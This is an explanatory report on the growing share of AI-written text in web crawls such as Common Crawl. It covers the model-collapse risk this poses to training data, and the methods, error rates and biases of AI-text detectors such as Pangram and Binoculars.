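# AI-written text in recent web crawls and the loss of reliably human training data

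## Why training on model output relies on human text

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of text, and until recently people had written nearly all of it. Since late 2022, language models have produced a growing number of web pages, reviews and forum posts, and the companies that build models also generate training text on purpose. Models trained only on model output tend to get worse with each generation. Developers usually protect against this by keeping human-written text, called the human-data anchor, in the training mix so that the model does not drift away from what people write. This protection depends on a continuing supply of text that people actually wrote and that still reflects the range of views they hold.

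Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), training it to predict each next one. The model gains most of its knowledge in this stage, including what it knows of people's opinions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks that a program can check. Post-training uses far less data. For Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, or about 130 to 1. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed most of Olmo 3's post-training recipe, used 2.1 million example answers and then 150,000 pairs of accepted and rejected ones.

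### How model output gets into training

Developers add some of the model-written text in training data themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says synthetic data has gone from a niche technique to a core part of how developers align models and teach them to reason. Developers also use it before post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an intermediate stage of 100 billion tokens that combines filtered web pages with synthetic text.

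In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the output of a "teacher", usually a stronger model. In self-training, a model learns from its own output. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), for example, a model gets math, science and coding questions without solutions, writes several candidate answers to each, judges them itself, and trains on the ones it accepts. Without a strict check, training on its own answers could make the model worse. Such a check makes sense for a math problem, but it has no obvious counterpart for a question such as whether the state should tax inheritance, where there is no correct answer to accept and the disagreement is what is worth preserving.

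Model output can also pass on traits that don't appear in the text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher model with a preference for owls generated data unrelated to owls, and a student model trained on that data acquired the preference. This happened only when the teacher and student started from the same underlying model, which limits how far the finding generalizes.

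Developers can train on model output by accident when they use text from the web, which *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes as the largest source of text for training language models. They usually get this text from web crawls, which are dated automatic collections of public pages. The open crawl they use most comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new one about once a month. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports that the August crawl ran from August 7 to August 20 and holds 2.14 billion pages. The crawler had never visited about a third of the addresses before, though a new address can hold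 old text.

Crawled pages have no reliable label for who or what wrote them, so a developer who wants only human text can unintentionally train on the output of a competitor's model. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) distinguishes this from deliberate distillation.

### Why rare views disappear first

Suppose a model has learned, with perfect accuracy, that 1 in every 100 texts on some question expresses a particular view. It generates 100 texts, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them expresses the view is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For a view that 10 in every 100 texts express, the chance is about 1 in 38,000.

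On average, the rare view stays as common as it was. In many of the rounds where it survives, it appears two or three times and becomes more common. But a model never trained on the view will not produce it, at least in this simple setting, so once the view disappears, it is absent from every later generation. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 53 percent after the second round and 62 percent after the third.

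Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, named the general version of this effect "model collapse". Over repeated training on model output, rare content disappears first, and later the output bears little resemblance to the original. Forgetting takes longer in real training collections, which are far larger than 100 texts. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that, for simple statistical models, the time it takes to forget an item grows roughly in proportion to how often the item occurred in the original collection. Bad luck in sampling would therefore take a very long time to erase a view that appears in a million documents.

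Models usually do not choose words with exactly the probabilities they learned. Common sampling methods favor likely text over unlikely text, and *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that this would make even a model that matched its data perfectly over-represent common content. One setting that affects this is temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the learned probabilities unchanged; below 1, it leans toward the likelier words. At 0.5, the procedure squares each probability and rescales the results. If a model gives "yes" a 99 percent chance and "no" a 1 percent chance, "no" then comes up about once in 10,000 answers instead of once in 100. A larger sample does not correct this, because the bias comes from the sampling method and not from chance.

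A view that is rare in a text collection may be common in some part of the world. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays the argument that low-resource languages (those with little training text) and marginalized communities are among the groups rarely represented in the data, and so may suffer collapse earlier and more severely.

### Keeping human text in the mix

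The proposed remedy is simple enough to write on one line. Xie and Hu's version, put into words, is:

next training mix = (1 − λ) × human text + λ × model output

Here λ (lambda) is the share of training data that is model output, from 0 to 1. When λ is 1, there is no anchor. When λ is lower, each round of training brings back some of the original variety, including views that the last model failed to produce. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses "anchor" in much this sense, for the original or authenticated data that a developer decides to retain.

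The effect of training on model output depends heavily on whether developers keep the old text. Under replacement, they discard the previous collection and train each model only on its predecessor's output, so the human text is gone after one round. Under accumulation, they keep everything and add each round of output to it. If every round adds as much text as the original collection held, human text makes up half the collection after one round, a third after two and a tenth after nine. Its share keeps falling, but the amount stays the same, so the text that expressed a rare view is still there. Keeping that text helps less if the developer can train only on a fixed-size sample of the growing collection, since each new model is then trained on less human text.

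Much of the early work on model collapse assumed that each new round of model output replaces the earlier training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that adding new output to the existing data is closer to what happens in practice, and found that doing so prevented collapse in small language models. The starting data they treated as real in those language-model experiments consisted of stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

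An archive from before late 2022 can serve as an anchor indefinitely in the sense that nobody can add AI text to it later, but it does go out of date. It contains no opinions about a law passed in 2025 and no record of how people have changed their minds since it was collected. Shumailov and colleagues therefore ask that developers preserve access to the original data and that new text not generated by models remain available over time. The one-line formula treats "human text" as a fixed quantity, whereas the worry about future training data is that this quantity is changing.

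The human text that models are trained on was never neutral. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) examined GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which was trained mostly on a filtered version of Common Crawl. English made up 93 percent of its training data, compared with about 45 percent of the internet in 2021, and was the first language of about 5 percent of the world's people. Only half the world was online, and in Africa 37 percent of men and 20 percent of women used the internet. When the researchers gave GPT-3 value-laden texts from several countries, its output sometimes shifted the values toward those dominant in the United States. The exercise was exploratory and the model is now very old, so the results are more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

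The imbalance in the source material persists. W3Techs (2026), which surveys website technology, found that 49.7 percent of sites were in English at the end of June 2026, while Spanish was next at 6.1 percent. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented in its data, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses for it to collect. So returning to text from before 2022 would restore an older bias along with the human authorship, and comparing old and new web text cannot by itself show how well either matches what people in general believe.

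### The argument that the anchor is weakening

The case for expecting trouble has five steps, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. A growing share of new text is model-written. Dated samples of web pages bear on this, provided that the researchers correct for mistakes in telling AI text from human text. The closest test is the new-page share, the proportion of recently published pages that contain AI-written text (which a model produced) or AI-edited text (which a person drafted and a model substantially revised). The stock share, the same proportion among all pages in a crawl, lags behind it because old human pages stay online. Visokay and colleagues estimate the stock share, and count both written and edited text.

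2. Nobody can reliably remove it. The evidence here is the performance of detectors: their sensitivity, or the share of AI texts that they correctly flag, and their false-positive rate, the share of human texts that they wrongly flag. The tests need to use the sort of pages that crawls contain, AI-edited ones included. Whatever the filter misses stays behind as contamination, meaning AI text in a collection that developers treat as human. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that published remedies for collapse assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the text, or holds labels. A public web crawl offers none of these.

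3. Model-written text expresses a narrower range of values. Testing this requires a comparison of the spread of moral and political viewpoints, with models and people addressing the same questions. A comparison of averages will not do, and neither will a finding that model prose is monotonous in style. Even a count of viewpoints can mislead. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained an image generator on a mix of real pictures of clothing and accessories and its own output. After six rounds a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. If opinions behave like handbags, which is far from certain, a position could keep its label in the statistics while its characteristic arguments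 fade.

4. People's own writing and answers move toward the output of models. This is human drift, and it differs from contamination in that the text really does come from a person. Experiments that randomly assign some people to write with a model are the natural test, especially if everyone later writes without one. Records of the same people's writing over several years would help too. *Technohybridism* (2026) draws a similar line between the closed technical loop, in which models train on model output, and an open social loop among people, which can have consequences without any retraining.

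5. Human data collected later therefore anchors less well. The direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with equal amounts of text collected as human before and after late 2022, and to compare the range of viewpoints that survives several rounds. "Less well" is a matter of degree: a partly contaminated collection could still hold a wider range of views than model output does, and still be worth keeping in the mix.

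Training data could come to reflect a narrower range of values in two ways. Developers could fail to remove AI text from their collections, or people themselves could change, in which case even the most careful sorting of human from machine text would make no difference. Both depend on model output being narrower in values than what people write. If it is not, contamination may still reduce variety of style or factual accuracy, but the specific concern about viewpoints has no basis. If it is, the remedy depends on the cause. Good records of authorship would keep AI text out of a collection, but they would not prevent changes in people themselves.

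## What AI-text detectors can and cannot show

A developer who wants to keep AI text out of a web crawl has to judge the pages by their words. An AI-text detector is a program that scores a text for signs of AI writing and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of human texts flagged by mistake (false positives) but increases the number of AI texts missed. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of AI text, cites results for one detector in which cutting the false-positive rate from 5 percent to 1 percent raised the share of missed AI texts from 20 percent to 27 percent.

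### Learning from examples

A supervised classifier learns to tell AI text from human text by training on labeled examples of both. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how Emi and Spero's company, Pangram Labs, built one. They started with about 28 million documents that people had written in 2021 or earlier. For some of these, they had language models write a "mirror", a new text that closely matched the content of the human one, so that the classifier could not rely on topic to tell them apart. After a first round of training, adding random examples no longer helped because most were too easy. They then ran the classifier over a large pool of human documents, generated mirrors of those it wrongly flagged, and trained it again with these harder examples.

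*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a detector that splits a long text into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a label.

EditLens, a newer method from Pangram Labs, places texts on a scale because AI-edited text does not fit a simple choice between "human" and "AI". Its training data contain human texts, AI-edited versions of them and fully AI-written texts, according to *MixDetect* (2026). *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats an EditLens score below 0.16 as human, a score from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited, and anything higher as AI-written. Pangram Labs has released an EditLens classifier that anyone can run, the open Pangram model, and sells access to a stronger detector, Pangram 4.

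Emi and Spero used only older human documents to avoid mislabeled examples, so their classifier learned how people wrote before chatbots became common. If people have since picked up phrases from chatbots, such a classifier could flag text they wrote without AI.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

Perplexity methods do not need labeled examples. They run an existing language model over a text and measure how well it predicts each word. The worse the predictions, the higher the perplexity. Text written by a language model tends to have lower perplexity than text written by people, even when a different model is used to measure it.

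Perplexity alone can mislead because it also depends on the subject. *DACTYL* (2025) gives the example of asking a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. The answer will combine words that rarely appear together, so its perplexity will be high even though a model wrote it.

Binoculars, which *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) introduced, corrects for this with a second model:

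1. One model measures the average surprise of the words in the text. This is the log-perplexity.
2. The method then measures how surprising one model's predictions for each next word are to the other model, and averages the result. This is the cross-perplexity, and it tends to be high when the subject is strange, whoever wrote the text.
3. It divides the first number by the second. A low ratio suggests AI text.

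Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dull memo a person wrote has a log-perplexity of 2.0 and a cross-perplexity of 2.0, while the chatbot's capybara story has 3.2 and 4.0. On perplexity alone, the memo would look more like AI text. But the ratio of log-perplexity to cross-perplexity is 1.0 for the memo and 0.8 for the story, and the lower ratio correctly identifies the story as AI text.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) describes a detector that uses a language model to calculate how likely each word in a text is, given the words before it. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a model gives "Joe" a 37 percent chance of coming after "President", "Biden" 24 percent and "Donald" 11 percent. The detector checks whether the actual words are likelier than typical samples from the model would be. If they are much likelier, a machine probably wrote the text.

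*Fast-DetectGPT* reports AUROC scores of 0.93 to 0.99 for models from 2023 or earlier. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Perplexity methods can misclassify famous human texts as AI-written, because these texts appear many times in models' training data and models predict them easily. Emi and Spero give the Declaration of Independence as an example, and He and Govindan's system wrongly flagged a website that hosts the Bible.

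Watermarking is a third approach, in which a developer builds a hidden statistical pattern into a model's word choices so that a matching detector can find it. This can work well for text from that model, but it cannot identify all AI-written text on the open web, because not all developers use watermarks and anyone can run a freely available model without one. A company filtering a crawl would also need a way to check for every developer's pattern.

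### Judging one text and estimating a share

Suppose a detector flags 72 percent of AI-written texts and 4.5 percent of human-written ones. If 2,500 of 10,000 texts are AI-written, it flags 1,800 AI texts and about 338 human ones, so roughly one flag in six is wrong. If only 100 of the 10,000 are AI-written, it flags 72 AI texts and about 446 human ones, so most flags are wrong. A flag on a single text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common AI writing is among similar texts.

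Checking text with a second detector may help, but the two can give different results. The newspaper study ran GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. The two detectors' labels differed for 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human. The comparison cannot show which detector was right.

Such disagreements can matter a great deal to a writer. According to Visokay and colleagues, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The story's author denied using AI, and the prize had not announced a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote their account.

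Estimating the share of AI text in a large collection is easier, because a researcher can correct for errors without knowing which texts they affect. The flagged share is made up of correctly flagged AI texts and wrongly flagged human ones:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

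true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example with 2,500 AI texts, the detector flags 21.4 percent of the collection. Subtracting 4.5 leaves 16.9, and dividing by 67.5 gives the correct answer of 25 percent.

The corrected estimate depends on accurate error rates. A researcher who mistakenly used a sensitivity of 90 percent would get an estimate of about 20 percent, and one who mistakenly used a false-positive rate of 1 percent would get about 29 percent. Visokay and colleagues excluded the open Pangram model's almost perfect results on test texts from the EditLens collection because the model had trained on other texts from the same collection. Including those results would have raised its measured sensitivity on fully AI-written English from 0.725 to 0.899 and lowered their estimate of AI text by roughly a fifth.

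Some studies need only the change in detector scores over time. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared how the average score changed in different groups of Reddit communities, without labeling any individual post. If the detector always scores a certain community too high, the error cancels out in the comparison unless the kinds of people who post there change.

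### Testing detectors on the web before 2022

The best way to measure a detector's error rate on web pages is to test it on web pages of known authorship. Visokay and colleagues used 30 Common Crawl collections from 2019 to 2021 as a control. AI text was rare enough then that they could treat nearly every flag as a false positive.

Each detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the human texts in standard test collections. On old web pages, the open Pangram model wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that combined English with another language. Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0 percent and 2.8 percent, respectively. The open Pangram model's errors tended to cluster on the same sites, which suggests it was often responding to page templates rather than the writing.

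The researchers ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 randomly chosen pages from the control period to check that the flagged pages were written by humans. It flagged two pages, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. Pangram Labs supplied credits for its detector, but the researchers say it did not direct their decisions. This is good evidence that the open model's flags were mistakes, though both detectors come from the same company.

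Old web pages can't be used to measure how much AI text a detector misses, so the researchers measured sensitivity on labeled test collections. On RAID, which contains mostly 2023-era AI text, the open Pangram model detected 72.0 percent of fully AI-written English text and Binoculars detected 72.7 percent. In other languages, they detected only 36.3 percent and 15.1 percent, respectively. Pangram 4 detected 70.8 percent of the same non-English texts, so much of what the open model missed was detectable. The non-English collection included Chinese, German and Russian but not French, Japanese or Spanish, so 36.3 percent is a rough estimate of the open Pangram model's sensitivity across non-English languages.

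Test results also may not carry over to the current web. Binoculars caught 34 to 73 percent of the AI text in the English test collections, but it flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent web pages that the open Pangram model flagged. Pangram may have flagged some of those pages by mistake, but the gap is large enough that Binoculars probably misses a much larger share of AI text on the web than it did in the tests.

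A harder problem is the lack of a comparable set of pages from 2026 that people certainly wrote. If a detector flags more pages than before, AI text may have become more common, or the detector may be making more mistakes on human text. Visokay and colleagues allowed for this by letting the error rates change once after the control period. Their estimate for August 2026, about 24 percent of pages, rises to 27.7 percent if the error rates are held constant, though that version fits the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift gradually, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent, and the data were not enough to tell this version from the one with a single change. Their reported range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent therefore leaves out considerable uncertainty about the detectors.

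### What a filter leaves behind

A developer who knows the share of AI text in a collection still has to remove it. The illustration below shows what would happen if a developer discarded every flagged page from each of two 10,000-page collections. The first uses a 25 percent share of AI text and the open Pangram model's measured error rates for English. The second uses a 17 percent share, the model's sensitivity for other languages and an assumed false-positive rate of 1 percent.

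| | English | Non-English |
|---|---|---|
| AI pages before filtering | 2,500 | 1,700 |
| AI pages removed | 1,800 | 617 |
| AI pages left | 700 | 1,083 |
| Human pages wrongly removed | 338 | 83 |
| AI share of the remaining pages | about 9% | about 12% |

The filter removes most of the AI text in the first collection but barely a third in the second. These figures are calculated as if every AI page were entirely AI-written. In practice, the filter's sensitivity also depends on how much of each page a model wrote and which model wrote it.

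A developer could instead discard only the pages that two detectors both flag. In Visokay and colleagues' data, the open Pangram model and Binoculars both flagged just 0.3 percent of the old English and bilingual pages, but only 58 percent of the AI texts in RAID. Requiring both flags would keep more human text than using the open Pangram model alone, but in the English example about 12 percent of the remaining pages would be AI-written, rather than 9 percent.

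Better detectors exist but cost more. He and Govindan spent about $100 to check 1,320 pages with Pangram's commercial detector. At that price, checking all 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl would cost about $160 million. A large AI company could probably negotiate a discount and skip pages with little text, but price is still a reason to use weaker detectors. He and Govindan estimate that classifying 100,000 websites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars.

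### Short, mixed and rewritten texts

Short texts are harder for detectors to classify. In a test cited by He and Govindan, Binoculars missed 4 percent of AI texts that were 256 tokens long and 20 percent of those that were 128 tokens long. The open Pangram model requires at least 50 words, and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters, or about 80 English words. These minimums exclude most individual comments and reviews. Ibrahim and Zaki set a minimum of 200 characters for Reddit, but Fast-DetectGPT still could not reliably separate AI comments from human ones.

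When a person and a language model write a text together, it is unclear what a detector should flag. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on essays and scientific texts, including 258 that people had written with a language model. The collection's creators had recorded how much of each text the language model wrote. The open Pangram model flagged 94 percent of these 258 texts, and Binoculars flagged 34 percent. Binoculars missed more than half of the texts in which the language model had written over three-quarters of the words. The Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which the language model had written less than a quarter of the words.

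Whether that last result is an error depends on the purpose. Visokay and colleagues count AI-edited pages as AI text, so for them a flag on a heavily edited page is correct. He and Govindan want to find websites with little human input. They made 328 test sites by having a model polish human pages, and their system labeled no more than three of these as mostly AI-written in any trial. They count this as a success, but it would be a near-total failure in a study of AI editing.

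AI editing also leaves fewer regular traces than AI writing from scratch, as the title of *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* indicates. The paper still found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. But a person can easily remove these words, and many people used them before chatbots existed.

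Rewriting an AI text, by hand or with another model, can replace the word choices a detector depends on. He and Govindan note that many evasion methods work, and they do not try to defend against them. Most people who publish AI text on the web probably do not care whether a detector finds it, but error rates measured on unaltered model output will be too low for pages whose owners do care.

### Whether detection must fail as models improve

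If a language model wrote exactly as people do, no detector could tell the two apart. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this idea into a mathematical limit, which *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives as:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV, the total variation distance between AI and human text, is the largest possible gap between the probability that a model's text falls in some set of texts and the probability that a person's does. It is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same texts. At a distance of 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875, and at 0.1 the limit is about 0.6, slightly better than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues also estimated that the distance was shrinking as models became more advanced.

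Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit is much less restrictive when a detector can examine several texts from the same source. They proved that as long as human and AI text differ at all, enough independent samples will make detection reliable. Suppose some mannerism appears in 55 percent of a model's texts and 50 percent of a person's. One text reveals almost nothing, but in 1,000 texts the expected counts are 550 and 500, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also criticizes the original limit for ignoring both text length and the number of samples.

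These results are compatible because the first concerns one text and the second concerns many texts known to share an author. He and Govindan's system missed about 15 percent of mostly AI-written websites when it judged each site from a single page, and about 1.5 percent when it used 15 pages per site. But of the sites they sampled from recent crawls that had any suitable pages, only about a third had 15. Sites where both people and models write also have no single author to identify. Chakraborty and colleagues' best possible detector would also need the exact probabilities with which people and the model produce each text, which nobody has.

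Perplexity methods have done poorly in recent tests. In 2025, He and Govindan's system, which uses Binoculars, missed only about 2 percent of the sites they made with Wix's website builder. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the system missed all 67 new sites. The typical page on the new sites had a Binoculars score of 0.97, compared with 0.86 on the old ones. The system also missed every site they made with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3, though they made only seven with each model.

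Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages that He and Govindan gave it, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014. Binoculars could not have classified more than 62.5 percent correctly at any single threshold. The AI text on these pages could therefore still be distinguished from human text, even though Binoculars did so poorly.

The mathematical limit can also be used to calculate a minimum distance between AI and human texts from a detector's AUROC. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives an AUROC of 0.9916. If that figure is accurate, the distance between the AI and human texts tested must be at least 0.87, far from the point where detection becomes impossible.

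Glickenhaus and colleagues work for the company that sells Pangram 4. The company reports that the detector misses 0.34 percent of AI texts, but other researchers have found higher error rates. Visokay and colleagues' results imply that it missed about 13 percent of the texts in RAID, in addition to the 29 percent it missed in other languages. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a competing detector, reports that Pangram 4 caught only 32 percent of AI-written math proofs when the text was extracted from PDF files. The best current detectors can do very well on ordinary English prose and poorly on other material, so a developer cannot safely apply one published error rate to a whole crawl.

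### Whose writing a filter would discard

The best-known complaint about detectors is that they wrongly flag second-language writing as AI-written. Emi and Spero report that Liang and colleagues (2023) tested several detectors on 91 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language and found that commercial detectors were consistently biased against non-native writers. Simple language is a plausible cause, because common words in common arrangements are easy for a model to predict.

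Later results suggest that developers can greatly reduce this bias. GPTZero still flagged 7.7 percent of the same essays after an update in October 2023. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none, although with only 91 essays, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 percent. In their larger, more informative tests, Pangram flagged none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English and about five of 5,600 essays (0.09 percent) by undergraduates at Asian universities. These are a vendor's tests of its own product and cover only student essays. In 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki still gave bias against non-native writers as a reason to avoid judging individual posts.

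The open Pangram model wrongly flagged 28.5 percent of human-written bilingual pages, which raises a similar concern for web crawls but does not show that the model is biased against bilingual writers. Common Crawl's language labels cover the whole page, so a menu or footer in a second language can be enough for a page to be labeled bilingual. Binoculars was not unusually inaccurate on these pages, and Pangram 4 wrongly flagged almost nothing in its sample of old pages. Whatever the cause, a filter using the open model would keep 955 of every 1,000 human-written English-only pages and 715 of every 1,000 bilingual ones.

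The two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used make their mistakes on quite different pages:

| Human pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram model | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English-only: .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only: .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English-only: .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only: 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
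| English-only: 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English-only: sites most central in the web's network of links | 7.9% | 3.8% |

Filtering with either detector changes the mix of human text. Binoculars would remove more short pages and more pages from universities and government, while the open Pangram model would remove more long pages and more pages from prominent sites.

Filtering out AI-edited text would remove the work of another group of human authors. If someone writes their own opinion in imperfect English and asks a chatbot to correct it, the open Pangram model would probably flag the edited text, and the filter would discard the person's opinion along with the chatbot's phrasing. People less confident in written English presumably have more reason to ask for such help.

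A detector's effect on the range of viewpoints in a training collection depends less on its average false-positive rate than on which pages it wrongly flags. Losing 4.5 percent of human pages at random would do little harm. But if a view appears mainly on a few sites, and the detector tends to misclassify pages that use their templates, the filter could remove most of the text expressing that view. Visokay and colleagues measured errors by language, length, type of site and position in the web's link network, but not by the opinions expressed, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

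## How much of the web is written with AI

Published figures for AI text on the web range from about 10 to 75 percent, partly because they cover different sets of pages. The stock share is the proportion of AI text among all the pages in a crawl, and the new-page share is the proportion among recently published pages only. The viewed share is the proportion of AI-written or AI-edited texts among those that people see.

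Suppose a crawl holds 1,000 pages, 700 from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and 300 from after. If 120 of the newer pages contain AI text, that is 40 percent of new pages (the new-page share) and 12 percent of all pages (the stock share). If readers spend most of their time on a few long-established sites, AI text might appear in only 5 percent of the pages they view (the viewed share). A developer who trains on a whole crawl needs the stock share, while one who mainly wants text about recent events needs the new-page share. The viewed share matters more for how AI text might influence people.

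### All the pages in a crawl

Visokay and colleagues have by far the largest sample. They drew 5.1 million pages on about 506,000 domains from 71 Common Crawl collections, dated January 2019 to August 2026. After removing menus, footers and similar material, they kept pages with at least 500 characters of text. They scored every page with the open Pangram model and those containing English with Binoculars, and used a statistical model to correct for both detectors' errors.

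Their estimate of the stock share for August 2026 is about 24 percent. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share varies a great deal across the web:

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
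| On the most central domains | 11.6% |
| On the least central domains | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| 150 to 299 words | 16.7% |
| 50 to 149 words | 15.2% |

"Central" domains are those with a high PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains that link to them. The most central of the researchers' six groups contains a few hundred domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two least central groups contain 99 percent of domains, 70.5 percent of pages and about 79 percent of the growth since December 2021. Most of their domains belong to small businesses, local organizations and individuals, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

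Some of these differences could arise because, for example, .com has more English pages than other domains. Adjusting .com and .gov to have the same mix of languages, lengths and link positions narrowed the gap between them only from 23.6 points to 18.9. The gap between English-only and non-English pages hardly changed.

The non-English figure is the least reliable because only one detector scored those pages, and its sensitivity in other languages is uncertain. In versions of the statistical model that let the detectors' error rates vary, the non-English share ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 percent, while the English-only share stayed between 32.2 and 33.6 percent. English pages almost certainly contain more AI text, but it is hard to tell whether they contain twice as much.

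Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, gives a much lower estimate of the AI-written share of existing web pages. Pew ran the open Pangram detection model on 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl collections. The model flagged 10 percent of the pages from July 2026 as AI-written, a figure Pew did not correct for detector errors.

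Both studies found AI text to be most common in the same parts of the web. In Pew's 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.4 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages and about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. The .edu and .gov figures are very rough because they are based on only about 16 and 5 flagged pages, respectively.

Pew also counted some habits of AI prose directly, without relying on a detector. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and words typical of AI prose, such as "delve" and "testament", rose from 11.9 to 26.0. Nearly all of the rise in these words had happened by early 2024, while the share of pages flagged by the detector kept growing, perhaps because newer models use other words more often. The counts support the finding that AI text has become more common, but they can't be used to measure its share because people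 use the same words.

### Recently published pages

In 2022, Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026 (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025). The studies that have since measured new pages report lower shares.

By mid-2025, an AI detector classified about 35 percent of sampled web pages as AI-written or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT, according to *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled pages from the Internet Archive for the months from August 2022 to May 2025 and took the earliest saved copy of each. They then ran Pangram's commercial detector on the page's longest paragraph, if that paragraph was in English and had at least 100 words.

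Dolezal and colleagues describe these as newly published websites, but the Archive may first save a page long after it appears online. Such late discoveries would add older human text to the sample and lower the figure. According to Visokay and colleagues, the sample also includes only one address per site, so small sites, where AI text is more common, count as much as large ones.

Among pages in the July 2026 crawl that carry a publication date, the detector flagged 35 percent of those published after ChatGPT's release, the same percentage that Dolezal and colleagues found. Pew Research Center notes that the two figures are comparable, but they cover different periods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for pages that first appeared around mid-2025, whereas Pew's combines more than three years of pages, including many from when AI text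 was rarer. Pew could read a date on only 10 to 15 percent of pages, and these are not a random subset.

Graphite, a marketing firm that specializes in search rankings, reports a higher figure in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), which estimates that about 50 percent of new articles are primarily AI-generated. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, the firm sampled 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl that had at least 100 words and were classified by the firm as articles or listicles. It checked them with three commercial detectors and counted an article as AI-generated only if most of its text appeared to be AI-written or AI-assisted. The share reached 35.9 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two, and it has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025.

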